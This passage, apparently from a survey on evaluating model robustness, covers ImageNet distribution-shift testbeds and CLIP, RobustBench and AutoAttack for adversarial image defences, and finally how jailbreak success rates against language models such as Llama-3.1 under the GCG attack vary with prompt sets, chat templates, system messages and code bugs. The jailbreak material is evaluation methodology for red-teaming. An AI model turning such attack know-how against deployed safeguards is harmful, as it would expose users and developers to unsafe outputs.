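Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the trend line, and several trained on a billion Instagram photographs were about 1.5 points above it. The most accurate network in the testbed, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), was trained on Google's 300 million internal images. Its accuracy fell 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points the trend predicted. Another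 network trained on the same images was 0.23 points below the line.

To test whether the amount of training data alone mattered, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the ImageNet training set. In a second series, they reduced the number of categories to 500, 250 and 125. Accuracy changed, but all the networks stayed on the same line. The amount of data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, at least for datasets no larger than ImageNet.

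Results on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, are a partial exception to the paper's pessimistic conclusion about robustness methods. Hendrycks and colleagues had introduced the dataset together with DeepAugment, a method that distorts training pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. When Taori and colleagues added both to the testbed, a network trained with DeepAugment and a related method scored 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment gave no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Among models with robustness methods other than attack training, robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.76 with robustness on ImageNet-R. Synthetic training can therefore help with a natural shift, but a gain on one natural shift is poor evidence that the method will help with others.

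### Why one model at a time would not do

A paper that introduces one method can report relative robustness because this requires comparing only two models. Measuring effective robustness requires fitting a line to results from dozens of models tested under identical conditions. Calculating the correlations also requires many treated models, each tested on both kinds of shift.

Small samples would also have led to opposite conclusions about whether more data improves robustness. A team that trained only the Instagram networks would have concluded that it does, and a team that trained only the unsuccessful network on Google's images would have concluded that it doesn't.

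Without a common baseline, a study can overstate how closely two kinds of robustness are related. In an earlier study of video, Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between a model's robustness on video and its accuracy on pictures with altered brightness, hue or saturation. In the testbed, comparable correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Taori and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. First, accurate models do well on both tests, which creates a correlation even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. Second, the earlier study used clips that nobody had checked for blur or missing objects.

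One network in the testbed allows a more direct check because it was trained on images with altered saturation. When the saturation of the test images changed, its accuracy fell by only 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. But this training barely helped on video, where its accuracy fell by 18 points and the ordinary network's by 19.

One weakness of a large collection of models is that nobody designed it as an experiment. The Instagram networks, for example, differ from standard ones in data, size and training procedure all at once. The testbed worked well for showing that a pattern existed and ruling out some explanations, but finding the cause usually required training new models that differed in one respect. The pattern has some independent support. At about the same time, Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 40 models on the same natural shifts and, according to Taori and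 colleagues, reached similar conclusions.

### How far the line extends

The 2020 results left open whether the straight line was peculiar to ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with a larger testbed of more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. It included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. The fit was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 across 219 models, 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, and above 0.99 for several alternatives to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Changing a model's size, settings or length of training moved it along the line but not off it.

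One exception is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in patches of tissue, where models are tested on samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals seen in training, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A baseline fitted to such scattered results would be meaningless, and so would any effective robustness calculated from it. Someone choosing a model for the new hospital would have to test it there.

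Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model in which the line appears. Let there be two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the inputs be points in $d$ dimensions scattered around $y\mu$ with spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the shift scales the centre $\mu$ by $a$, pushes it a distance $s$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $c$. Substituting the new values gives

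$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{s}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. What remains is a line with slope $a/c$ that is the same for every classifier, however its makers trained it. (The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does.)

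The derivation requires $\theta$ to be independent of $\Delta$. The linear trend can break if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses $\Delta$ to suit it, or if extra training data contain information about the shift. The theoretical model also assumes that the scatter keeps its shape, which Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 images. The fit was only 0.44 when they added ordinary random noise, but 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Real photographs are far more complicated than the model's two round clouds of points, but the model correctly predicted a case where the trend weakens, which is some evidence for it.

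### CLIP and the models that were missing

Nearly all the testbed's networks had trained on ImageNet at some stage, even those that were first trained on a much larger dataset. OpenAI's CLIP learned by matching 400 million images to their captions. It can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet's examples, by comparing each picture with the category names, which is called zero-shot classification.

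*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used the testbed's measure, effective robustness, and most of its natural shifts. Zero-shot CLIP models were far above the line and shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. OpenAI's researchers then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly, so most of the effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

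Taori and colleagues expected larger datasets to bring diminishing returns and thought progress would probably need new algorithms. Within a year, CLIP had produced much larger gains with fewer than half as many images as the Instagram networks. The 2020 findings were accurate for the models then available, but almost none of them were zero-shot, so the findings could not show how much robustness a network might lose when adapted to ImageNet.

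CLIP differed from earlier networks in its training data and in learning from language, and either might have made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates the two with ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with text attached. CLIP-style models trained on these captions followed roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and were far less robust than OpenAI's models. Language supervision alone therefore does not explain CLIP's robustness, and the training data is the leading candidate.

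By 2022, a different measure also showed a large gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* found that only three classifiers kept 90% of their accuracy on natural shifts: CLIP and two similar models that were each trained on over a billion captioned images. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) kept 81%.

### Whose ordinary accuracy?

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy under a shift with its accuracy on familiar data, and for CLIP the familiar data are not ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr, using ImageNetV2 as the shift. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models looked more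 robust when the ordinary test set was drawn from YFCC. This happened because models are less accurate on an unfamiliar test set, which lowers the accuracy expected of them under the shift.

Their remedy is to predict accuracy under the shift from two ordinary accuracies at once, $x$ on ImageNet and $z$ on the other collection:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,z)=w_1\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_2\operatorname{logit}(z)+b$$

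With two baselines instead of one, the fitted line becomes a plane. For models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points with one baseline to 0.00 with two. For YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. A formula with an extra term will always fit the same points at least as well, so the better evidence comes from downloaded models that Shi and colleagues had left out of the fit. For those trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. On ImageNet-R, however, the same models were still 7.5 points above the plane.

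The study also contains a real case of the population effect from the worked example. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to ImageNet-trained models, so those models average about zero by construction. Shi and colleagues fitted their single-baseline line to a mixture that included LAION models, and the 37 models trained only on ImageNet then averaged −9.45 points on ImageNet-R.

Researchers disagree about which comparison to prefer. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) acknowledges that the advantage disappears when YFCC is the starting point, but keeps ImageNet as the reference, where most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than supervised or fine-tuned ones. The ImageNet reference is useful to someone who wants a sketch classifier and knows only its ImageNet accuracy, because CLIP recognises more sketches than that accuracy suggests. Judging whether CLIP's training method would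 yield more robustness from any given dataset requires taking the training data into account, and by that test the method adds little.

The two-baseline measure is also harder to apply. It requires a test set from each model's training data, and OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot calculate the measure for CLIP, whose results started the argument.

### Whether the shifts are still shifts

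A sketch is an unusual input for a network trained only on photographs, but not for one trained on a large part of the web. Taori and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, when they asked the makers of the Instagram dataset how many artistic renditions it contained. Shi and colleagues raised it again for CLIP.

Test images that also appear in CLIP's training data seem to have little effect on its measured accuracy. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for near-duplicates of the images in 35 test collections. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a model can become familiar with sketches of bananas from images outside the test set, and a search for duplicates cannot detect that.

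In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue for synthetic shifts. They easily found LAION images with the same kinds of defects as ImageNet-C, the public collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures. Using features extracted by a CLIP network, they measured a distance from LAION of about 40 units for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own replacement. The replacement uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

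The 58 models Li and colleagues tested varied much more on the new distortions than on ImageNet-C, where recent models all score near the top. The new distortions are harder partly because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each so that either people or a reference network could only guess. Their difficulty is therefore not a good measure of their unfamiliarity. The search for similar images gives more direct evidence about unfamiliarity, although finding examples doesn't establish how common they are.

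Familiarity doesn't explain all of the progress either. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the new distortions, which were probably absent from their training data. Training on web images also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on corrupted pictures. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the largest CLIP model kept about 94% of its accuracy on natural shifts but only 68% on artificial ones.

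There is less evidence for natural shifts. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that test sets defined by style, such as sketches, overlap with LAION. ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 need separate investigation because they differ from ImageNet in viewpoint, setting and selection more than in style.

The test sets have remained in use longer than the 2020 models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still lists ImageNet as in-distribution and ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch as natural shifts, although it studies CLIP models, whose training distribution was never ImageNet. These labels reflect the datasets' history more than the models' training data. Accuracies on these sets remain useful for comparing models, but calling the difference between two accuracies "robustness" requires some knowledge of the training data.

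Zero-shot models also require a choice of text to go with each category name, a setting the original grid did not need. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses a sentence about a sketch for ImageNet-Sketch and one about an artistic rendering for ImageNet-R, so the researcher tells the model which shift to expect. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses an ensemble of 80 handwritten prompts across its ImageNet test sets. The choice of text can matter a good deal, since average effective robustness rose by 5 points when OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP each test set's own category names. Before 2021, a checkpoint and a folder of images were almost enough to define a cell of the grid, but two zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch are comparable only if the prompts match too.

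## Comparing defences under one attack: RobustBench

In the ImageNet testbed, all the models in a column of the grid classify the same photographs. An attack program instead alters the images separately for each model, searching for changes that fool that model. If one defence scores higher than another, it may be more robust, or the attack may have been worse at finding the changes that fool it.

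### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a model that scores 60% under the attack its developers chose may have a true robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Some methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no allowed change alters the network's answer. RobustBench lists one network for which such proofs cover 32.24% of the test images, while attacks leave 32.64% correctly classified, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and for most other models the provable bound is far too low to be useful. Croce and colleagues therefore compare the upper bounds found by attacks, which makes the quality of the attack critical.

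The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step and $P$ does the trimming. The search fails if the step size is badly chosen or the gradient is uninformative. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to the usual loss, cross-entropy. If $z_j$ is the model's score for class $j$, $p_j$ the corresponding probability and $y$ the correct class, then

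$$\nabla L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla z_j$$

When the model is nearly certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term in the gradient is close to 0. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The probability of cat is then about 87%, and PGD has a gradient to follow. If all the classifier's scores are multiplied by 100, every image keeps the label it had, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of cat is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, and the researcher counts it as robust.

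Something similar happened with a network published by Atzmon and colleagues. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and an improved version of PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. When Croce and Hein switched to a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which anyone can run without choosing settings for each defence. Two of the four are versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One version (APGD-CE) uses cross-entropy, and the other (APGD-DLR) uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

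$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the photograph of the cat, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$, and it stays at −0.5 if the scores are multiplied by 100. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine likely wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It is called a black-box attack because it uses only the model's scores, whereas the white-box attacks also use gradients from inside the model.

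The program runs the attacks in sequence, each on the images where the previous ones failed, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The combined figure can therefore be lower than the result of any single attack. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each of four networks classifies correctly. The first two are the popular public models of Madry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Pang and colleagues trained the third with a different loss, and Xiao and colleagues changed how the layers of the fourth pass on signals.

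| Attack | Madry | Zhang | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14 | 84.92 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| APGD-CE | 44.75 | 55.28 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| APGD-DLR | 44.28 | 53.10 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 53.45 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 59.43 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four | 44.04 | 53.08 | 0.00 | 18.50 |

FAB failed on every image against Xiao's network but reduced the accuracy of Pang's to zero. Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on Madry's and Zhang's networks and the strongest on Xiao's. A researcher who chose only one attack in advance could therefore have overestimated a network's robustness.

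Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the single exception it came within 0.03 points of a figure that had required a far more expensive attack. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not ones of this size. The order of the defences changed too:

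| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Adversarial training means attacking a network during training and teaching it the right answers for the altered images. Madry and colleagues' 2018 version ranks last of the five defences by reported figures but second under AutoAttack. Three later methods reported figures more than 10 points higher but did worse under AutoAttack.

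### What the leaderboard fixes

RobustBench grew out of a list of AutoAttack results. Its main leaderboards let each colour value change by up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4 on ImageNet. Another leaderboard limits the total size of the change instead. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, where researchers had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same.

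The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. One evaluation of a fairly large CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single data-centre chip, and repeating it with four random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Developers who submit a defence must have a public paper describing it and share the checkpoint, at least privately. They can temporarily list a score they computed themselves, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the checkpoint.

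Three kinds of model are not eligible:

- **Models whose gradients are mostly zero.** A network that first rounds every colour value to a few coarse levels is an example. Most tiny changes to the image disappear in the rounding, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction.
- **Models with random components.** They may answer differently each time they see the same image, so robust accuracy needs another definition, and the randomness also makes gradients noisy.
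- **Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions could discourage research on the excluded methods. A defence that relied on randomness would be left off the list even if it worked, so the top model ranks first only among eligible models.

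Each entry lists the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy found in any known evaluation. The leaderboard ranks models by the lower figure.

A mistake in shared code affects every team that uses it, but it only has to be found and fixed once. In May 2022 the maintainers discovered that their test on corrupted ImageNet pictures had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. Croce and colleagues report that fixing this swapped the top two entries.

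### From 52.4% to 7.4%

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao et al., 2019) proposes a network that keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer (for example, 100 of 1,000) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, and the scores then jump. The loss is roughly flat over very short distances and shifts abruptly between them, so a gradient computed at one point is misleading about the loss further away. The designers intended this to defeat attacks that follow gradients.

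In their own tests, robust accuracy was 52.4%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the gradient-based attacks in the original paper took only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted from another point. The only black-box test was a transfer attack, which finds images that fool a separately trained copy of the network and tries them on the real one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls that test weak and not adaptive. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of about 50% robust accuracy.

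CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the network classifies 7,928 of them correctly without an attack. A robust accuracy of 52.4% would mean that it still classifies 5,240 correctly under attack. Under AutoAttack, it classified only 1,850 correctly. Croce and colleagues then made a minimal adaptation. They had noticed that Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, worked on this network, so they ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one. After that, only 740 images, or 7.4%, were still classified correctly.

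That 7.4% is still an upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues studied another network that combined the same defence with adversarial training and had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher robust accuracy, so adding the defence made the network less robust.

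Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 CIFAR-10 images) beyond the other three attacks. Square Attack uses less information about the model than the gradient-based attacks do, so it should not beat them by much. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The RobustBench maintainers mark such an entry as potentially unreliable, try adaptive attacks themselves and invite others to do the same. In 2021 the network by Xiao and colleagues was the only one they had marked.

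### Can a standard attack be enough?

Croce and colleagues' case for using one attack on every model has roughly these steps:

1. When an attack greatly overestimates robustness, the usual reason is that something in the model obstructs the search.
2. Most obstructions are of a few known kinds, and the three restrictions exclude them.
3. On the remaining models, AutoAttack comes close to the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.
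4. Where it doesn't, the gap between Square Attack and the other attacks usually gives a warning, and someone can design an attack for that model.
5. Researchers can therefore estimate the robustness of eligible models accurately, mostly without adaptive attacks.

The second step relies on past experience, so it offers little protection against a new kind of obstruction. The third and fourth are claims about evidence, which readers can test using the leaderboard.

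Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the opposing view before RobustBench existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they argue that a strong defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They want every defence to face an adaptive attack built after the defence is complete, and they compare this attack to evaluating a model on test data. By that analogy, a fixed public attack resembles a test set that everyone has already seen. Designers can run AutoAttack before publishing and keep any change that raises the score, whether or not it makes the model more robust.

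Tramèr and colleagues supplied the main evidence for this view. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, often reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

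The two sides are partly discussing different models. At least three of the 13 defences relied on randomness, so RobustBench would have excluded them. AutoAttack had mixed results on two others. It overestimated the robustness of Xiao's network by at least 11 points, but it reduced the robustness of Pang's network from a reported 31.4% to zero without any tailoring.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) proposed a compromise, a program that searches combinations of known attack techniques for one that suits a given defence. Across 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. This shows that a program can do a good part of the tailoring, contrary to what Tramèr and colleagues concluded, although people still had to invent new techniques. The results are also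 a reason not to rely on AutoAttack alone.

The maintainers reply that adaptive attacks are useful but slow, and that nobody can standardise them because each is different by definition. RobustBench describes the two kinds of evaluation as complementary, and the leaderboard's second column of scores reflects this. The reply is reasonable, but scores in that column are somewhat less comparable. Every model's AutoAttack score comes from the same procedure, while its best-known score also depends on how hard people have tried to break it, so a model that nobody has tried to break can keep an inflated score.

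### Earlier attempts: RobustML and DEEPSEC

RobustML is a website that collects claims about defences together with outsiders' evaluations of them. It relies on adaptive attacks alone and requires no baseline attack, so a defence that no outsider has examined has only its designers' figure. Croce and colleagues call the site a valuable contribution but say that outside evaluations arrived too rarely for it to give a full picture of the field.

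DEEPSEC, built by Ling and colleagues, had the opposite problem. It produced many results, but Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that most of them were meaningless, for reasons that go well beyond the averaging over attacks mentioned earlier.

The most basic fault was that DEEPSEC made its altered images by attacking an undefended network, then tested every defended network on those same images. The ImageNet testbed also gives every model the same photographs, which is the right procedure for natural shifts. In DEEPSEC, however, it meant that no attack targeted the defence being tested, so a high score showed only that the defence resisted images made to attack another network.

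DEEPSEC's code also had errors. On the same model, one simple attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's version and 66% in Carlini's. DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training used too small a network and ran for 20 passes through the data instead of the 83 the method called for, and it appeared worse than a weaker method. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each. RobustBench largely avoids such errors in the defences because it loads the original developers' checkpoints instead of rebuilding their methods.

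Some of DEEPSEC's tests also allowed very large changes to the image. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a limit of 0.5 per pixel lets an attacker turn any picture uniform grey, which leaves no correct answer. DEEPSEC tested limits up to 0.6, where it recorded a lower attack success rate than at 0.2. A competent attack cannot do worse under a higher limit, since it could always make the smaller change, so this result alone should have shown that something was wrong.

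DEEPSEC's results all came from one framework but were still not comparable. Even the differences between attacks were hard to interpret. DEEPSEC had published no error bars, and when Carlini ran one attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. In one comparison, the apparently better attack's success rate was based on 134 images and the other's on 1,000.

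### The leaderboard in 2026

In 2021 the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 63 entries, and the model zoo offered 89 networks across all its datasets. By April 2026 RobustBench listed 99 entries on that leaderboard, and the zoo had 206 networks, including ordinary ones kept for reference. The best robust accuracy had risen from 66.56% to 73.71%. The new leader still uses adversarial training, with a larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images. No entry has a publication date later than 2024.

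An ordinary network ranks last, with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. *VanillaBench* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it criticises the list for having no ordinary models, though a single one provides little basis for comparison.

Other attacks have produced lower scores than AutoAttack for 16 of the 99 entries. For 11 of these, the difference is between 0.01 and 0.13 points, and the lower score comes from the developers' own evaluation with an additional attack. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists lower scores from MALT, a 2024 attack, for two entries, with differences of 0.01 and 0.06 points. For networks that rely on adversarial training alone, AutoAttack therefore seems about as good as the alternatives people have tried.

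The other five CIFAR-10 entries fell further, by 0.37 to 11.1 points. One is Xiao's network, and another is an ensemble whose developers had tested it with a customised version of AutoAttack. The remaining three add a component to an existing robust network, as does one entry on the CIFAR-100 list. Because the original networks are on the leaderboards too, one can check whether the component helped:

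| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component appears to help under AutoAttack and to do harm under a better-suited attack. MeanSparse simplifies the signals inside a trained network. Its scores fell under AutoAttack's own version of PGD, modified only to use a smooth substitute for the MeanSparse component when computing gradients. Adding images that fooled the original network was enough to lower the neural ODE's scores. Without these corrections, a MeanSparse network would rank first.

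The warning had mixed success. RobustBench marks the neural ODE and Xiao's network as potentially unreliable, but apparently not the MeanSparse networks. This is a gap in the fourth step of the argument, because the warning depends on attacks disagreeing, and they may not disagree if a component hampers them all. About a third of the entries, mostly older ones, have "Unknown" in the warning column.

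For the 83 entries without a lower figure, the leaderboard does not show how many people have looked for one. Still, the pattern helps readers interpret the list. A lead of several points between two adversarially trained networks is probably real. An improvement from attaching a new component to an old network does not deserve much trust until it has been tested with an attack designed for that component.

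### Testing attacks on many models

The model zoo also helps people who develop attacks, since they had mostly relied on Madry's and Zhang's networks. By 2021, the best and second-best attacks on Madry's CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 percentage points, and the second and third by 0.04, which is three and four images out of 10,000. AutoAttack's own results vary by one or two images from run to run, so such a small lead is weak evidence of which attack is better in general.

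Comparing AutoAttack's component attacks on only two networks can be misleading. APGD-CE came within half a point of the best single attack on Madry's network and within about two points on Zhang's, so someone who had tested only those two would reasonably conclude that the choice of loss hardly mattered. On Pang's network, however, APGD-CE left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while two other attacks left none. Across their 49 models, Croce and Hein found that APGD-CE was at worst 89 points behind the best attack, FAB 59 points and APGD-DLR less than 12. To make this comparison, they had to collect networks from individual research groups and retrain some that nobody had released.

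Other groups soon used the zoo for such comparisons. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used RobustBench to test a method that automatically combines attacks, including AutoAttack's components.

A larger collection reduces the risk of tuning attacks to particular models but does not remove it. In 2021 every network in the zoo was a variant of one design, the ResNet. The zoo has since added several other designs, especially for ImageNet. But most of its attack-resistant models still rely on adversarial training, and all of them had to satisfy the three restrictions. An attack that does well on the whole zoo may therefore do poorly on a different kind of defence.

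Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with similar compute. They would then have to re-evaluate every model on the leaderboard, which they could do because they required a checkpoint for each entry.

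## Language models: why reported attack success rates differ

RobustBench can rank defences because it tests every model with the same attack program and the same limit on how far an image may change. Jailbreak research has no such common attack or limit, so each team decides most of the details itself. Two laboratories can download the same language model, test it with the same published attack, and still report very different attack success rates, even if all their choices are sensible. Each has to choose a set of harmful requests, format them for the model, decide how long to run the attack, collect the answers and count the successes.

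### Choosing the prompts

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, look for sources of error at each of these steps. Common prompt sets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many papers use only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that researchers often don't explain which prompts they used or why. If one laboratory uses the first 100 prompts in HarmBench and another picks 50 that look difficult, their results will probably differ even if everything else matches.

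Using fewer prompts saves a team computing time, but anyone who wants to compare a new attack with that team's has to rerun the older methods on the same 50 prompts, assuming they can find out which 50. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing every new prompt set with a small fixed subset for development and basing the main claims on the full set. HarmBench has had a development subset since 2024. Computing time is still an obstacle, though, and Beyer and colleagues' own experiments, described below, use only 100 prompts.

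Attack success rates depend as much on the contents of a prompt set as on its size. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. When Chu's team put each of the 160 requests to various models once, without any attack, 31% to 52% of the answers counted as successes. A laboratory that uses this set will therefore tend to report higher rates than one that uses only clearly harmful prompts.

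### Formatting the request

Before a chat model receives a user's request, software places the text in a chat template, which adds markers to show where each turn begins and ends, and often puts a system message with general instructions in front. The laboratory also chooses the numerical precision of the model's weights. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 saves memory but changes the model slightly.

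To measure how much such details matter, Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six set-ups. They used the first 100 HarmBench prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the attack worked at any of its 250 steps.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's template with a system message, strict filter against inputs that no user could type, 16-bit weights | 77% |
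| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Looser filter | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of the five set-ups that include a system message, and the attack's success rate ranges from 71% to 85% across them. Without the system message, the attack succeeded much less often. According to Beyer and colleagues, the developer's instructions call for a system message with this model but not with the older Llama-2, so a laboratory that applied one rule to both would test one of them in the wrong set-up.

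This experiment used only 100 prompts, so each percentage point is a single prompt. The six-point drop with 8-bit weights could easily be chance if, for example, the two runs disagreed on 20 prompts, 13 in one direction and 7 in the other. The 14-point effect that Beyer and colleagues attribute to 8-bit weights comes from comparing two set-ups, at 71% and 85%, that also had different templates. The 30-point effect of the system message is too large to be chance.

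A coding mistake can change the reported success rate as much as any of these choices. Llama-2 begins each answer with a spacing token that attack software has to take into account. On 100 prompts, GCG succeeded 91% of the time when the code handled this token correctly and 63% when it didn't. The bug is easy to miss because the token doesn't appear in printed text and the faulty code runs without an error message. Researchers who missed it would overestimate Llama-2's safety, just as a weak attack inflates an image classifier's robust accuracy.

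### How many prompts a comparison needs

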